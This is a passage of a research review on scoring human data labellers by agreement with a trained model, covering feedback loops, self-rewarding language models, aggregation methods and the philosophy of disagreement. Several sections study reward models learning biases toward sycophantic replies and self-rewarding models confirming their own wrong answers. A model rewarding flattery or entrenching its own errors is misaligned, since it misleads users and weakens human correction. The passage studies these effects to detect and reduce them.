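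The simulated labellers erred independently, and no model took part in the voting. In the production system, a category's model is added to the voters once it has passed a quality check. Its weight starts at 1 and changes by the same rule as the labellers' weights. Because the model was trained on the results of earlier votes, it is likely to agree with later ones, and ten agreements in a row would raise its weight to the maximum. It would then tie with two new labellers who both disagreed with it. If an established labeller agreed with the model, the new labellers would be outvoted and lose some of their weight, and the model's answer would become a label for its next training.

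Beskorovainyi warns that this arrangement may lead the model to reinforce its own errors, and proposes safeguards without testing them. The simulation therefore provides evidence about the weighting rule but not about the loop through the model. The rule's insensitivity might limit the damage. In the three-labeller example, log-odds weights gave the third labeller more than twice an expert's weight. Under Beskorovainyi's rule, all three weights would approach the maximum of 2 as long as each labeller agreed with the result more than half the time, so the experts could still outvote the third labeller.

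### When the loop changes what people answer

The calculations so far assume that labellers stay in the system and that being judged does not change their answers. If the system only changes how much weight each labeller's answers get, a developer can later reanalyse the same answers with equal weights. The effects are harder to undo when labellers are dismissed or change their answers.

Dismissing labellers who disagree with the learner removes people who could later help correct it. In the three-labeller example, a rule that dismisses anyone who disagrees with the learner on more than 20% of items would remove both experts. Someone might later notice the error and correct the learner by hand. If the labellers had been weighted instead of dismissed, the experts' scores would then rise to 0.95, and their votes would keep the learner right. After the dismissals, only the third labeller is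 left, and further training on that person's labels would bring the error back. If the developer rescored before retraining, the third labeller would disagree with the corrected learner on 22% of items, and the same rule would leave no labellers.

Paying labellers for agreement can lead them to give the model's answer instead of their own. Suppose a platform gives a bonus to anyone who matches the model on at least 90% of items. An expert who answers honestly matches it on 77% and does not qualify. An expert who can guess the model's answer on the 200 items, and always gives it, matches on 96% and earns the bonus, but their accuracy falls from 95% to 76%. If both experts do this, a majority vote no longer helps, because nobody reliably gives the right answer. The developer might mistake the rise in agreement for better work.

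The shift among Community Notes raters after Twitter introduced Rating Impact may be an example of such conformity, although those raters stood to gain influence rather than money. Scores can matter to labellers even without a bonus. Ahadi and colleagues warn that sending the hardest items to the highest scorers could affect how others perceive or reward a labeller's skill. A labeller who knows this has a reason to protect an early score.

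People can also move towards the model's answer without any incentive, simply because they see it first. This effect, called anchoring, may explain why the committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions in the study by Shi and colleagues did worse than unaided ones on the items Sonnet got wrong. A developer who displays the learner's answer to speed up labelling risks making every labeller more like the third one in the example.

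Anchoring also makes it hard to check a model's predictions afterwards. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) note in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that doctors who have already seen a prediction are unreliable judges of whether it was right. They recommend recording the doctor's opinion both before and immediately after the prediction for a random sample of patients. The change in opinion measures how much the model has influenced the doctor.

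### Loops through medical decisions

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) simulates a loop in which a model's mistakes change the outcomes it later learns from. The model predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death for someone who would have survived, and the doctor trusts it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die. The hospital then records a death, and the model learns from that record as if its prediction had been correct.

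The researchers used 31,269 records from a Boston hospital covering 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients had died. The simulation recorded some or all of the model's false predictions of death as actual deaths in the data for its next update. If the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the survivors and every such mistake becomes a label, 18% of all labels change, and about 64% of the recorded deaths in that data are false.

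Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only once, but with feedback, the model that was never updated did better. In another test, the updated model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors, although AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable. The ranking hardly changed even as more patients crossed the threshold for a prediction of death. Making the simulated doctors more sceptical weakened the loop considerably.

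The 2022 study assumed complete trust in most of its tests and examined what else affects the speed of the decline. When the model initially flagged 20% of survivors, a neural network with four hidden layers declined much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. Regularisation, which restricts how closely a model fits its training data, slowed the decline substantially. Keeping the original data also helped. When each update used only a sliding window of recent data, frequent updates did more damage because the window soon contained no labels from before the model's deployment.

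Adam and colleagues halved the number of false labels in two ways. They either used a stricter threshold, which cut the share of survivors flagged from 20% to 10%, or let the model flag 20% but kept a random half of those mistakes from becoming labels. The random corrections preserved the model's performance much better. A stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes, whereas random correction also contradicts the model where it is confident. By the same logic, labellers who contradict confident errors may be disproportionately valuable, yet scoring by agreement penalises them most.

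Three familiar methods for finding bad labels did poorly on mistakes caused by the feedback loop, because the model already predicts the labels it has caused. One of these methods discards labels on the items the model is least confident about. On income data, all three found random mistakes better than chance would, but were worse at finding the loop's mistakes. On credit data, none of them beat chance at finding the loop's mistakes.

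The loop in these experiments is stronger than self-confirmation through labellers, because a false prediction changes the label directly, whereas a reliability weight only changes how much each person's answer counts. The experiments are also simulations, mostly of the worst case, which corresponds most closely to labellers who defer to the model completely. The results with sceptical doctors suggest that partial independence helps a good deal.

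A model that learns from its own predictions can still improve. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) describes models that select some of their own predictions on new data as training labels and try to limit the resulting errors. These models generally did better than models that weren't updated. The benefit of learning from new data can outweigh the harm from wrong labels, at least when the model starts out mostly right and chooses its labels carefully.

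### Loops in self-rewarding language models

Experiments on language models that reward their own answers measure more directly how a self-made standard affects training. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. As in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, one version of the model attempted each problem several times and rewarded the attempts that gave its most common answer.

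When the most common answer is right, every reward is correct. When it is wrong, the method rewards the attempts that gave it and withholds reward from any that were right. Suppose that 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, four give the right one and two give another wrong one. Then 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. In such cases, the share of wrong rewards equals the share of attempts giving the common wrong answer plus the share giving the right one. The method therefore does the most damage when the model is confidently wrong.

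The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six mathematics tests. The first column of figures gives the average accuracy over eight attempts, and the second gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in those eight attempts.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
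| Model's most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training on the most common answer produced more than half the gain in average accuracy that training on the correct answers did, so a model can learn something useful from its own consensus. But after training, the model solved fewer problems in at least one of its attempts. One likely reason is that it had learned to repeat its usual answer, even on problems where it had occasionally found the right one. Judging its own answers nearly halved its average accuracy. Tan and colleagues' remedy, which pools the answers of two models, reached 37.5%.

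To find out what causes the damage, Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on arithmetic problems with artificial rewards, which let them change one property of the rewards at a time. More errors in the rewards slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. For a given amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own answers improved learning when its most common answer was right and harmed it when that answer was wrong.

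That last result matches the two stable outcomes in the three-labeller example, but the experiment involved no people. Without new human answers to contradict the model, its errors had less to correct them than they would in a system with human labellers. In such a system, the correct answers may already be in the data, and a developer can sometimes break the loop just by changing how much weight those answers get.

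## Whether disagreement shows that the labeller is wrong

A developer who scores labellers by their agreement with the learner assumes that every item has a right answer and that the learner is probably right about it. The developer concludes that a labeller who disagrees is probably wrong and deserves less trust. Either assumption can be false, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow even when both are true.

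### Whether there is a right answer

Whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on who is looking at it, but it is less clear what would make a labeller wrong about which of two jokes is more offensive. Coyne argues that what counts as wrong depends on why the developer wants the label, and distinguishes three roles that labellers can have.

Some labellers are there to answer as the system's designers would if they had time to look at every case. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against a labeller to agree with them less than 75% of the time. A labeller in this role who disagrees with the designers is wrong by definition. But the model can replace the designers as the standard only to the extent that it has already learned their preferences.

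Two labellers who disagree about a fact, such as whether a reply gives the right date, can't both be right, but they can both be right when their labels are evidence of what a community thinks. Suppose that 30 people in a representative group of 100 find a joke offensive. The model should learn that 30% share, but a model that always gives the most common answer will label the joke inoffensive. If the developer then drops everyone who disagrees with the model on jokes like this, the recorded share falls from 30% to zero, although all 100 people reported their reactions correctly. For this kind of evidence, Coyne recommends training on the share of people who gave each answer and advises against judging labellers by gold items or by their agreement with one another.

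Labellers can also have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it matches an independent standard. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. One example is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups of people should determine a classifier's decisions, and in what proportions. Here disagreement with the learner isn't an error, because the learner has no authority to decide the question. Removing dissenters would also undermine the group's authority, which comes from being a random or representative sample of the population.

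Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone crowd worker has any authority, and adds that a group probably has it only if the designers consent to be bound by its decisions. Labellers with authority can still misread a question or click the wrong button, so a developer may have reason to check their answers. Many projects leave the labellers' role unclear. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't make clear whose standard to apply, so two careful labellers could disagree because they were answering different questions. Coyne proposes splitting the task into parts and deciding the labellers' role in each. A developer could then score labellers on whether they spot a false date, but not on their taste in tone.

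### Whether the learner is probably right

When an item does have a right answer, the developer still needs some reason to think that the learner has found it. The labels alone may not provide one. Dawid-Skene, which compares labellers with one another, illustrates the problem in its simplest form. For items that are either harmful or harmless, it describes the data with the share of items that are harmful, π, and each labeller's chance of giving each answer when the truth is "harmful" and when it is "harmless". The probability of a particular set of answers to one item is

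π × (chance of these answers if harmful) + (1 − π) × (chance of these answers if harmless)

Suppose that every true answer is the opposite of what the developer believed. The share of harmful items becomes 1 − π, and each labeller's two sets of chances swap. The two terms in the sum also swap, so the total is the same. Both accounts therefore fit the labels equally well, however many labels there are. A labeller who is right 95% of the time in the first account is right 5% of the time in the second. The agreement identity has the same symmetry, since replacing a with 1 − a and m with 1 − m leaves the agreement rate unchanged.

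Developers usually choose between the two accounts by assuming that labellers are right more often than not. This is reasonable for most tasks, because people who read the items seldom get most of them backwards. But the assumption only rules out reversing all the answers at once. Suppose that, in the example of two experts and a third labeller, the regional greeting really is an insult, so that only the answers to the 200 disputed items are reversed. The learner is then right on all 1,000 items, the third labeller on 94% and each expert on 77%, so everyone is still right more often than not. The shared mistake now belongs to the two experts instead of the learner and the third labeller. A statistical model that lets accuracy vary between kinds of item gives no reason to prefer either account, so someone has to find out what the greeting means.

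The same difficulty arises with preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. It describes the person by a reward function R, which scores each action, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who always picks the shorter of two replies may like short replies and choose well, may like long replies and consistently choose against that preference, or may have no preference and follow a habit.

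One might hope to rule out the strange explanations because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and found that this doesn't help. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who always acts against their own wants behaves identically to someone who has the opposite wants and acts on them, and a program describing the second person needs only a short addition to describe the first. Some empty explanations, such as a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards, are among the simplest. A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue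 for this last point but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values that can't be learned from the choices themselves. The reward model with labeller sensitivities, described earlier, contains one such assumption, that a labeller's sensitivity, ρ, can't be negative. The model predicts a choice from ρ × d, where d is the difference in score. Reversing the sign of every score and every sensitivity would leave all its predictions the same, so the rule that ρ can't be negative determines which replies count as good.

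The learner may still be right in most cases. People often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about rationality, which a developer can also rely on. But when a reward model treats a labeller's choice as a mistake, that judgement depends partly on assumptions that didn't come from the labels.

### What a single disagreement shows

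Suppose the developer has established from gold items that the learner is right 80% of the time. It doesn't follow that the learner is probably right when someone disagrees with it. Each expert in the three-labeller example disagrees with the learner on 230 items and is right on 190 of them, or 83%. If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the chance that the labeller is right in a dispute is

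a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + m(1 − a))

When the labeller is more accurate than the learner, the learner is wrong in more than half of their disagreements. To judge which of them is more likely to be wrong, the developer would already need to know the labeller's accuracy, which the agreement score is supposed to measure.

A disagreement can still be evidence about the labeller's general reliability. Suppose a new labeller is equally likely to be 95% or 80% accurate. A 95% accurate labeller disagrees with the learner on 23% of items and an 80% accurate one on 32%, so a single disagreement lowers the chance that this labeller is the more accurate kind from 50% to 42%. Yet the labeller still has a 64% chance of being right on the disputed item. It would be reasonable to trust this person slightly less than before and still take their answer over the learner's.

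The best defence of scoring by agreement generalises this reasoning. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of someone who sees an acquaintance claim online that vaccines cause autism. If she has good reason to believe that they don't, the claim should lower her trust in the acquaintance. One of the models they examine, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, makes this precise. It assumes that a source is either always right or answers at random, like the hammers and spammers in Khetan and colleagues' example. Let r be the chance that a labeller is a hammer, and let h be the probability, before hearing the labeller, of the answer that the labeller then gives. With two possible answers, the chances afterwards are

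labeller is a hammer = hr / (hr + (1 − r)/2)

labeller's answer is right = h(1 + r) / (h(1 + r) + (1 − h)(1 − r))

The table applies these formulas to a labeller who contradicts the learner, assuming that half of all labellers are hammers.

| Learner's confidence in its own answer | Chance that the labeller is a hammer | Chance that the labeller's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
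| 80% | 29% | 43% |
| 95% | 9% | 14% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |

The loss of trust is justified if the learner's confidence is justified. If the learner is 99% confident that the greeting is an insult but is wrong, the same arithmetic leads it to lose almost all trust in the people who know better.

The labeller's answer should also change the learner's prediction, as the last column shows, and a method that scores labellers against a fixed prediction omits this update. The omission has a large effect when several labellers disagree with the learner. Suppose the learner is 95% confident and five labellers independently contradict it. Scoring each of them against the original prediction gives each a 9% chance of being a hammer. Taken together, their answers raise the probability that the learner is wrong to 93%, and each labeller's chance of being a hammer to 62%, which is higher than before they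 disagreed. If the five share a mistake, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### Trust based on one's own beliefs

Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning how far to trust a source. In the outcome-based way, one waits until the truth is known, as when a birth confirms a pregnancy test. In the belief-based way, one compares the source's reports with one's current beliefs. Scoring labellers against the learner's predictions is belief-based.

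The philosopher Erik Olsson's model of belief-based trust allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. It starts with a belief b, the probability that a claim is true, and a spread of possible accuracies for the source with an average of t. When the source supports the claim, the new belief is

tb / (tb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

and the model reweights each possible accuracy x in proportion to

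xb + (1 − x)(1 − b)

If the source denies the claim, the same formulas apply to the claim's opposite. The second expression is the agreement identity with c removed and b in place of the learner's accuracy.

A model that strongly believes a claim can end up treating contrary evidence as support. Suppose the model starts 99% confident in a claim that a source repeatedly denies, and its trust in the source, meaning the estimated chance that the source is right, averages two-thirds. The first two denials reduce trust to 0.50 and then 0.41, while confidence falls only to 98.0%. Because trust is now below one-half, the third denial counts as evidence for the claim and raises confidence to 98.6%. Yamagata and colleagues' Pac-Man agent used the same kind of reversal to learn from bad advice, but it could use the game's points to identify which advice was bad.

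Computer simulations have produced discouraging results for belief-based trust. The basic test began with *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018). In it, an agent receives ten reports from a single source about whether a claim is true. Merdes and colleagues ran the test for both the Olsson model and a version of the Bovens-Hartmann model that updates after every report. They tried 21 levels of source accuracy, from always wrong to always right, with 21,000 runs at each. The agents started undecided about the claim, with a trust in the source of about two-thirds. Neither way of updating trust made their final beliefs much more accurate than those of an agent whose trust stayed at 0.66. When the source was well above chance, the Olsson agents did slightly worse than the agent with fixed trust. None of the agents recognised a source that was usually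 wrong.

When agents in the Olsson model knew in advance how often claims of this kind were true, and nearly all or nearly none were, their trust in the source came close to its actual accuracy. But their beliefs improved much less, and they virtually ignored the source's reports. A learner that is right about almost everything may similarly be able to estimate its labellers' reliability fairly well, but have little use for their answers where it is already confident.

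Results for groups are more mixed. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports simulations in which 50 agents shared their views with neighbours while receiving evidence that was right 66% of the time. Agents that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the updating agents settled into opposing camps, each counting contrary reports as support for its own view. The agents had no loyalties or motives, so the updating rule was enough to produce the split.

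Handling reports one at a time causes part of the problem, because an early belief then affects how much later reports count. Suppose an agent in the Olsson model starts with a belief of 50% and receives three reports for a claim followed by three against. It ends at 56%, or 44% if the order is reversed, whereas an agent with fixed trust returns to 50% either way. Merdes and colleagues explain that the correct Bayesian calculation considers all the reports together, which removes the effect of order. They think this is unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report, but a developer who keeps the raw labels could do it. The initial level of trust would still matter, and reports about a single claim can't show whether that level was right.

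In most labelling projects, unlike in these simulations, each person answers many separate questions. If the learner is right about most of them, its mistakes on a few may do little harm to the scores. The simulations are more relevant when a group of items all depend on the same judgement, such as the meaning of one word.

### Judging a labeller apart from the dispute

Philosophers have debated a similar circularity in disagreements between people. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends Independence, the principle that someone deciding how much another person's opinion on a question should count should set aside the reasoning behind their own opinion on it. Otherwise a layman could dismiss a crowd of experts by arguing that they must be mistaken because his own view is true.

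Christensen gives the example of two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Even philosophers who reject his general position usually concede that the first friend should now be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45. The first friend can't defend $43 just by repeating the reasoning that led to it, because the disagreement calls that reasoning into question.

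Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, similarly argues that people should give the opinions of their equals the same weight as their own. In his example, two people who seem equally good at judging horse races disagree about which of two horses won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right just because the judgement was their own, the dispute would be some evidence that they were the better judge. After many such disputes, they could conclude that they were superior without checking any results, which Elga considers absurd. A system that scores labellers against its own predictions goes further than the 70% in the example, because it counts every disagreement as the labeller's error.

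A developer can consult the learner without violating Independence. A developer with no view on an item can treat the learner and the labeller as two advisers and weigh them by their past accuracy, if there is a record of it that neither adviser produced. The principle applies when the learner's predictions are the only evidence of its accuracy, or when the system uses the disputed prediction to decide how much the labeller's answer should count in correcting that prediction.

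The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that giving equal weight to both sides ignores who reasoned well. In a case that Christensen discusses, the evidence supports a 20% probability for some claim. One person correctly arrives at 20%, while an equally respected colleague arrives at 80%. If they average their estimates, both end at 50%, although only one made a mistake. In another case, the evidence again supports 20%, but the two people arrive at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%. Kelly finds it hard to believe that two people could become reasonable just by averaging their errors.

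Christensen agrees that the pair at 80% aren't reasonable. He says Independence concerns only how to respond to the other person's opinion, and the original evidence still counts against people who misread it. This is a good reply, but it limits what the principle can do for labelling. When a learner and a labeller share an error, they have no disagreement to resolve, and treating each other as equals will not reveal the mistake. Kelly thinks the person who correctly arrived at 20% should give the colleague's opinion some weight but still end up below 50%. This does little to help a learner that can't tell whether its own assessment was correct, though a developer can sometimes check by looking at the item again.

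Some claims, however, seem too absurd to deserve equal weight. Elga trusts his local weather forecaster, but says that if she predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. This looks like a counterexample to Independence, because his reason for distrusting her seems to be the same as his reason for not expecting eggplants. But Elga's version of the equal weight view can allow for this. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* explains that his version relies on what a person would have thought before considering the disputed claim and learning the adviser's opinion of it. Anyone could have said in advance that a forecaster who predicted eggplants would probably be unwell. The same paper warns that the equal weight view would become trivial if this allowance were extended to everyone who rejects an argument that one finds compelling.

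A developer could make similar judgements before training, for instance that anyone who labels a blank image as a cat isn't looking at the images. RIME's rule for reversing labels is different because it uses the reward model's own predictions to determine which answers are too improbable to accept.

The wider debate is unsettled. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) acknowledges that conciliationism, the view that people should become much less confident when their equals disagree, has attracted mostly criticism. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's principle but endorses a revised form of it, so not all critics want to abandon the idea.

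Brauer points out in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either one particular piece of reasoning or reasoning of that type. Which meaning to use is an open question, and the answer affects whether held-out predictions can count against a labeller. Suppose a labeller and the learner disagree about 100 posts that contain the regional greeting. On the narrow meaning, the developer may use the first 99 disagreements to decide how much the labeller's answer to the last post should count, because the learner made a separate prediction for each post. On the broad meaning, none of the 100 predictions can count against the labeller, because they all depend on the same disputed reading of one word.

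## Yardsticks the model did not produce

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by comparing labellers with something other than the learner's predictions. But each alternative misses some kinds of error, and the learner's own error can affect several of them.

### Gold items and expert checks

The developer mixes gold items into the ordinary work and records the share that each person gets right. If a labeller's accuracy is a and the n gold items are a random sample of the work, the score has a standard error of

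√(a(1 − a) / n)

For someone who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the score is 8 points with 25 gold items, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. Most scores fall within two standard errors of the truth, so on 25 items this person could easily score anywhere from 64% to 96%. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. Someone who labels 400 items would then answer 20 gold ones, with a standard error of about 9 points. Twenty items are enough to catch someone who guesses but too few to rank two competent people. More gold items mean more work for experts, and *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) names this expense as the method's main drawback,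 along with the inaccuracy of small samples.

Gold items can also miss an error that affects only one kind of item. If one post in 100 contains the regional greeting, a random set of 100 gold items has a 37% chance of including none of them. Easy gold items are even less likely to reveal the error. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers verified descriptions of images in batches of 58 questions, with three checks hidden in each batch. One check falsely paired "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such checks catch people who aren't looking, but someone who misreads the greeting would pass them all.

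Preferences have no obvious right answers to test labellers against. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing them with comparisons that have a highly certain answer and look like the rest of the work. A pair that divides careful people evenly can't be used to measure effort, and labellers who can spot a test may try hard only on that question. In experiments on the Prolific platform, questions chosen this way revealed labellers' behaviour better than the usual survey checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer. But the researchers used a reward model to select the questions, so this yardstick isn't fully independent of models. If a reward model is confidently wrong about a pair and nobody checks it, labellers will be tested against the wrong answer.

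Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that gold items can also leak, because the gold set is small enough for a group of workers to identify by pooling information. Their system, a browser plug-in and a shared server, still works when the platform randomises the questions or generates them by program. In tests with data from a real platform, workers spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, so overall quality rose. The gold score would still overstate how accurate these workers were on the other questions. A larger gold set makes leaks less useful, and the image study used 11,290 different checks to stop workers from memorising them.

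None of this helps if the people who set the gold answers share the learner's error. In the three-labeller example, suppose they also take the greeting for an insult. Their answers are then wrong on the same 200 items as the learner's, and scoring against them gives each expert labeller 0.77 and the third labeller 0.94, as before. They might share the error because they all come from outside the region, or because they saw the learner's prediction before deciding. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing people from varied backgrounds and hiding the prediction until they have answered.

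### Tracing biased labels with a small expert set

A few expert answers can go further if the developer uses them to check the training labels instead of testing each labeller. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this for reward models. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more:

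influence = −(gradient of the trusted set's loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

Each gradient describes how a loss changes with the model's parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the rest of the training data constrains those parameters. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. Although the gradients come from the reward model, the trusted set determines what counts as worse.

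Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and reversed some of the labels to imitate two biases. In one version, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer replies, and in the other, 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. The trusted set for the length bias contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred reply was short and helpful, and the set for sycophancy contained 171 in which it was objective and helpful.

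The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen altered label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. Two of those other methods relied on the reward model's own confidence, so the trusted set added information that the model lacked.

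The researchers also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. They judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct, so deleting all 100 would have discarded a good deal of useful data.

Fifty trusted comparisons were enough to detect the biases, and preparation for 100,000 comparisons takes a manageable 11 hours or so of computing. Knowing which bias to look for is harder, because each trusted set targeted a particular one. The source of the examples also matters, since using a trusted set from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC to 0.62. If the trusted set contained the learner's error, the method would flag the labels that could correct that error.

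These tests identify biased labels, but a developer could also assess each person by averaging the influence of their labels. In a further simulation, an expert called Alice labelled 432 comparisons and a non-expert called Bob labelled 8,218. They saw the same qualities in each reply but prioritised them differently. Adjusting Bob's priorities according to the influence of his labels raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. An algorithm made the adjustments, so it is unclear how well a real person could follow such feedback.

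### Comparing labellers with one another

Dawid-Skene, the standard method for comparing labellers who answer the same items, dates from 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), its inventors wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. It works as follows:

1. For each item, take the share of labellers who gave an answer as the first estimate of the chance that it is true.
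2. Fill in a confusion matrix for each labeller. A post with a 70% chance of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful post and 0.3 of a harmless one.
3. Average the chances over all items to estimate how common each true answer is.
4. Recalculate the chances for each item. For each possible true answer, multiply how common it is by each labeller's chance of responding as they did if it were true, then scale the results to add up to 1.
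5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

Khetan and colleagues' method uses nearly the same arithmetic, but takes the learner's predictions as the truth when it fills in the matrices.

Step 4 can overturn a majority. Suppose that 10% of posts are harmful and three people label one post. Two are right 90% of the time and the third is right 60% of the time, whether a post is harmful or harmless. One 90% labeller answers "harmful", the other answers "harmless", and the 60% labeller answers "harmful". The product for "harmful" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.0054, and for "harmless" it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.0324. The post has a 14% chance of being harmful, despite the two-to-one vote.

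The method assumes that labellers err independently once the true answer is known. It also assumes, like Khetan and colleagues' proof, that a person's response depends on the item only through its true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Both assumptions fail if several people misread the same greeting. The table shows the effect in the three-labeller example. It uses a simplified version of the method that gives each labeller a single accuracy, and it assumes plenty of items. In the last row, a second person who shares the learner's error replaces one of the experts.

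| Source of the estimate | Expert | Labeller who shares the learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with the learner | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Two experts and one who shares the error, compared with one another | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| One expert and two who share the error, compared with one another | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With two experts, comparing the labellers with each other recovers their true accuracies and avoids the mistake the learner would have caused, but with only one expert it reverses the ranking, even though it doesn't use the learner's outputs. If the two people who share the error outvote the expert on a post with the greeting, the method gives their answer about 98.5% confidence. As with the three agreement rates that included the learner, nobody could detect the problem from the votes alone.

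A majority vote would also get most of these posts wrong, but in other cases Dawid-Skene can do worse than a majority vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives examples where it does better and where it does worse. When a few experts work among many spammers, Dawid-Skene identifies the experts, which a majority vote doesn't do. When some labellers are expert in only one type of item, Dawid-Skene can give them most of the weight and mislabel the other type. A developer who suspects a shared error on one type of item should therefore estimate labellers' reliability separately for that type, which requires more labels.

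### Reliability estimates from preference votes

Huang and colleagues apply Dawid-Skene to chatbots in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO doesn't count the policy being trained as a labeller, so the policy's mistakes can't raise the estimated reliability of people who share them. A labeller may prefer either reply or call a tie, and RGPO estimates the probability of each of these three verdicts for every comparison. It drops comparisons for which a tie is most likely and weights the rest by consensus, as described earlier.

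The main test used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with votes from 227 people. Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjusted for reply length.

| Model and training method | AlpacaEval 2, without / with RGPO | Arena-Hard, without / with RGPO |
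|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 35.6% / 38.3% | 43.7% / 46.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 60.5% / 63.3% | 36.1% / 37.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 42.0% / 42.9% | 51.9% / 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 50.8% / 52.0% | 78.2% / 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 73.1% / 80.1% | 82.8% / 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IPO | 54.6% / 55.8% | 81.3% / 80.9% |

Most of the gains are modest, and two of the Arena-Hard scores fell slightly. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which labellers are reliable. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an equal vote, so it trained on fewer and less contested comparisons. Removing the comparisons labellers had said they were least confident about brought a smaller gain, raising Llama's DPO score on Arena-Hard to 45.2%. This suggests RGPO does more than remove doubtful cases, but it doesn't show how much the reliability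 scores contribute.

Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, add to the doubt. The dataset doesn't record who gave each vote, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six positions in which votes appear as a separate person. RGPO still helped, mostly with SimPO. They argue that the positions differed systematically in scoring, which may be so, but a position's score doesn't necessarily measure any one person's reliability. On MultiPref, where the identities were known, the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little.

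Both benchmarks use automatic evaluators, and neither dataset has known correct preferences. The experiments therefore can't show what RGPO does when most labellers share a preference, such as one for flattering replies. The table of accuracies above suggests that RGPO would rate the labellers who resist flattery as unreliable.

### Asking the same person twice

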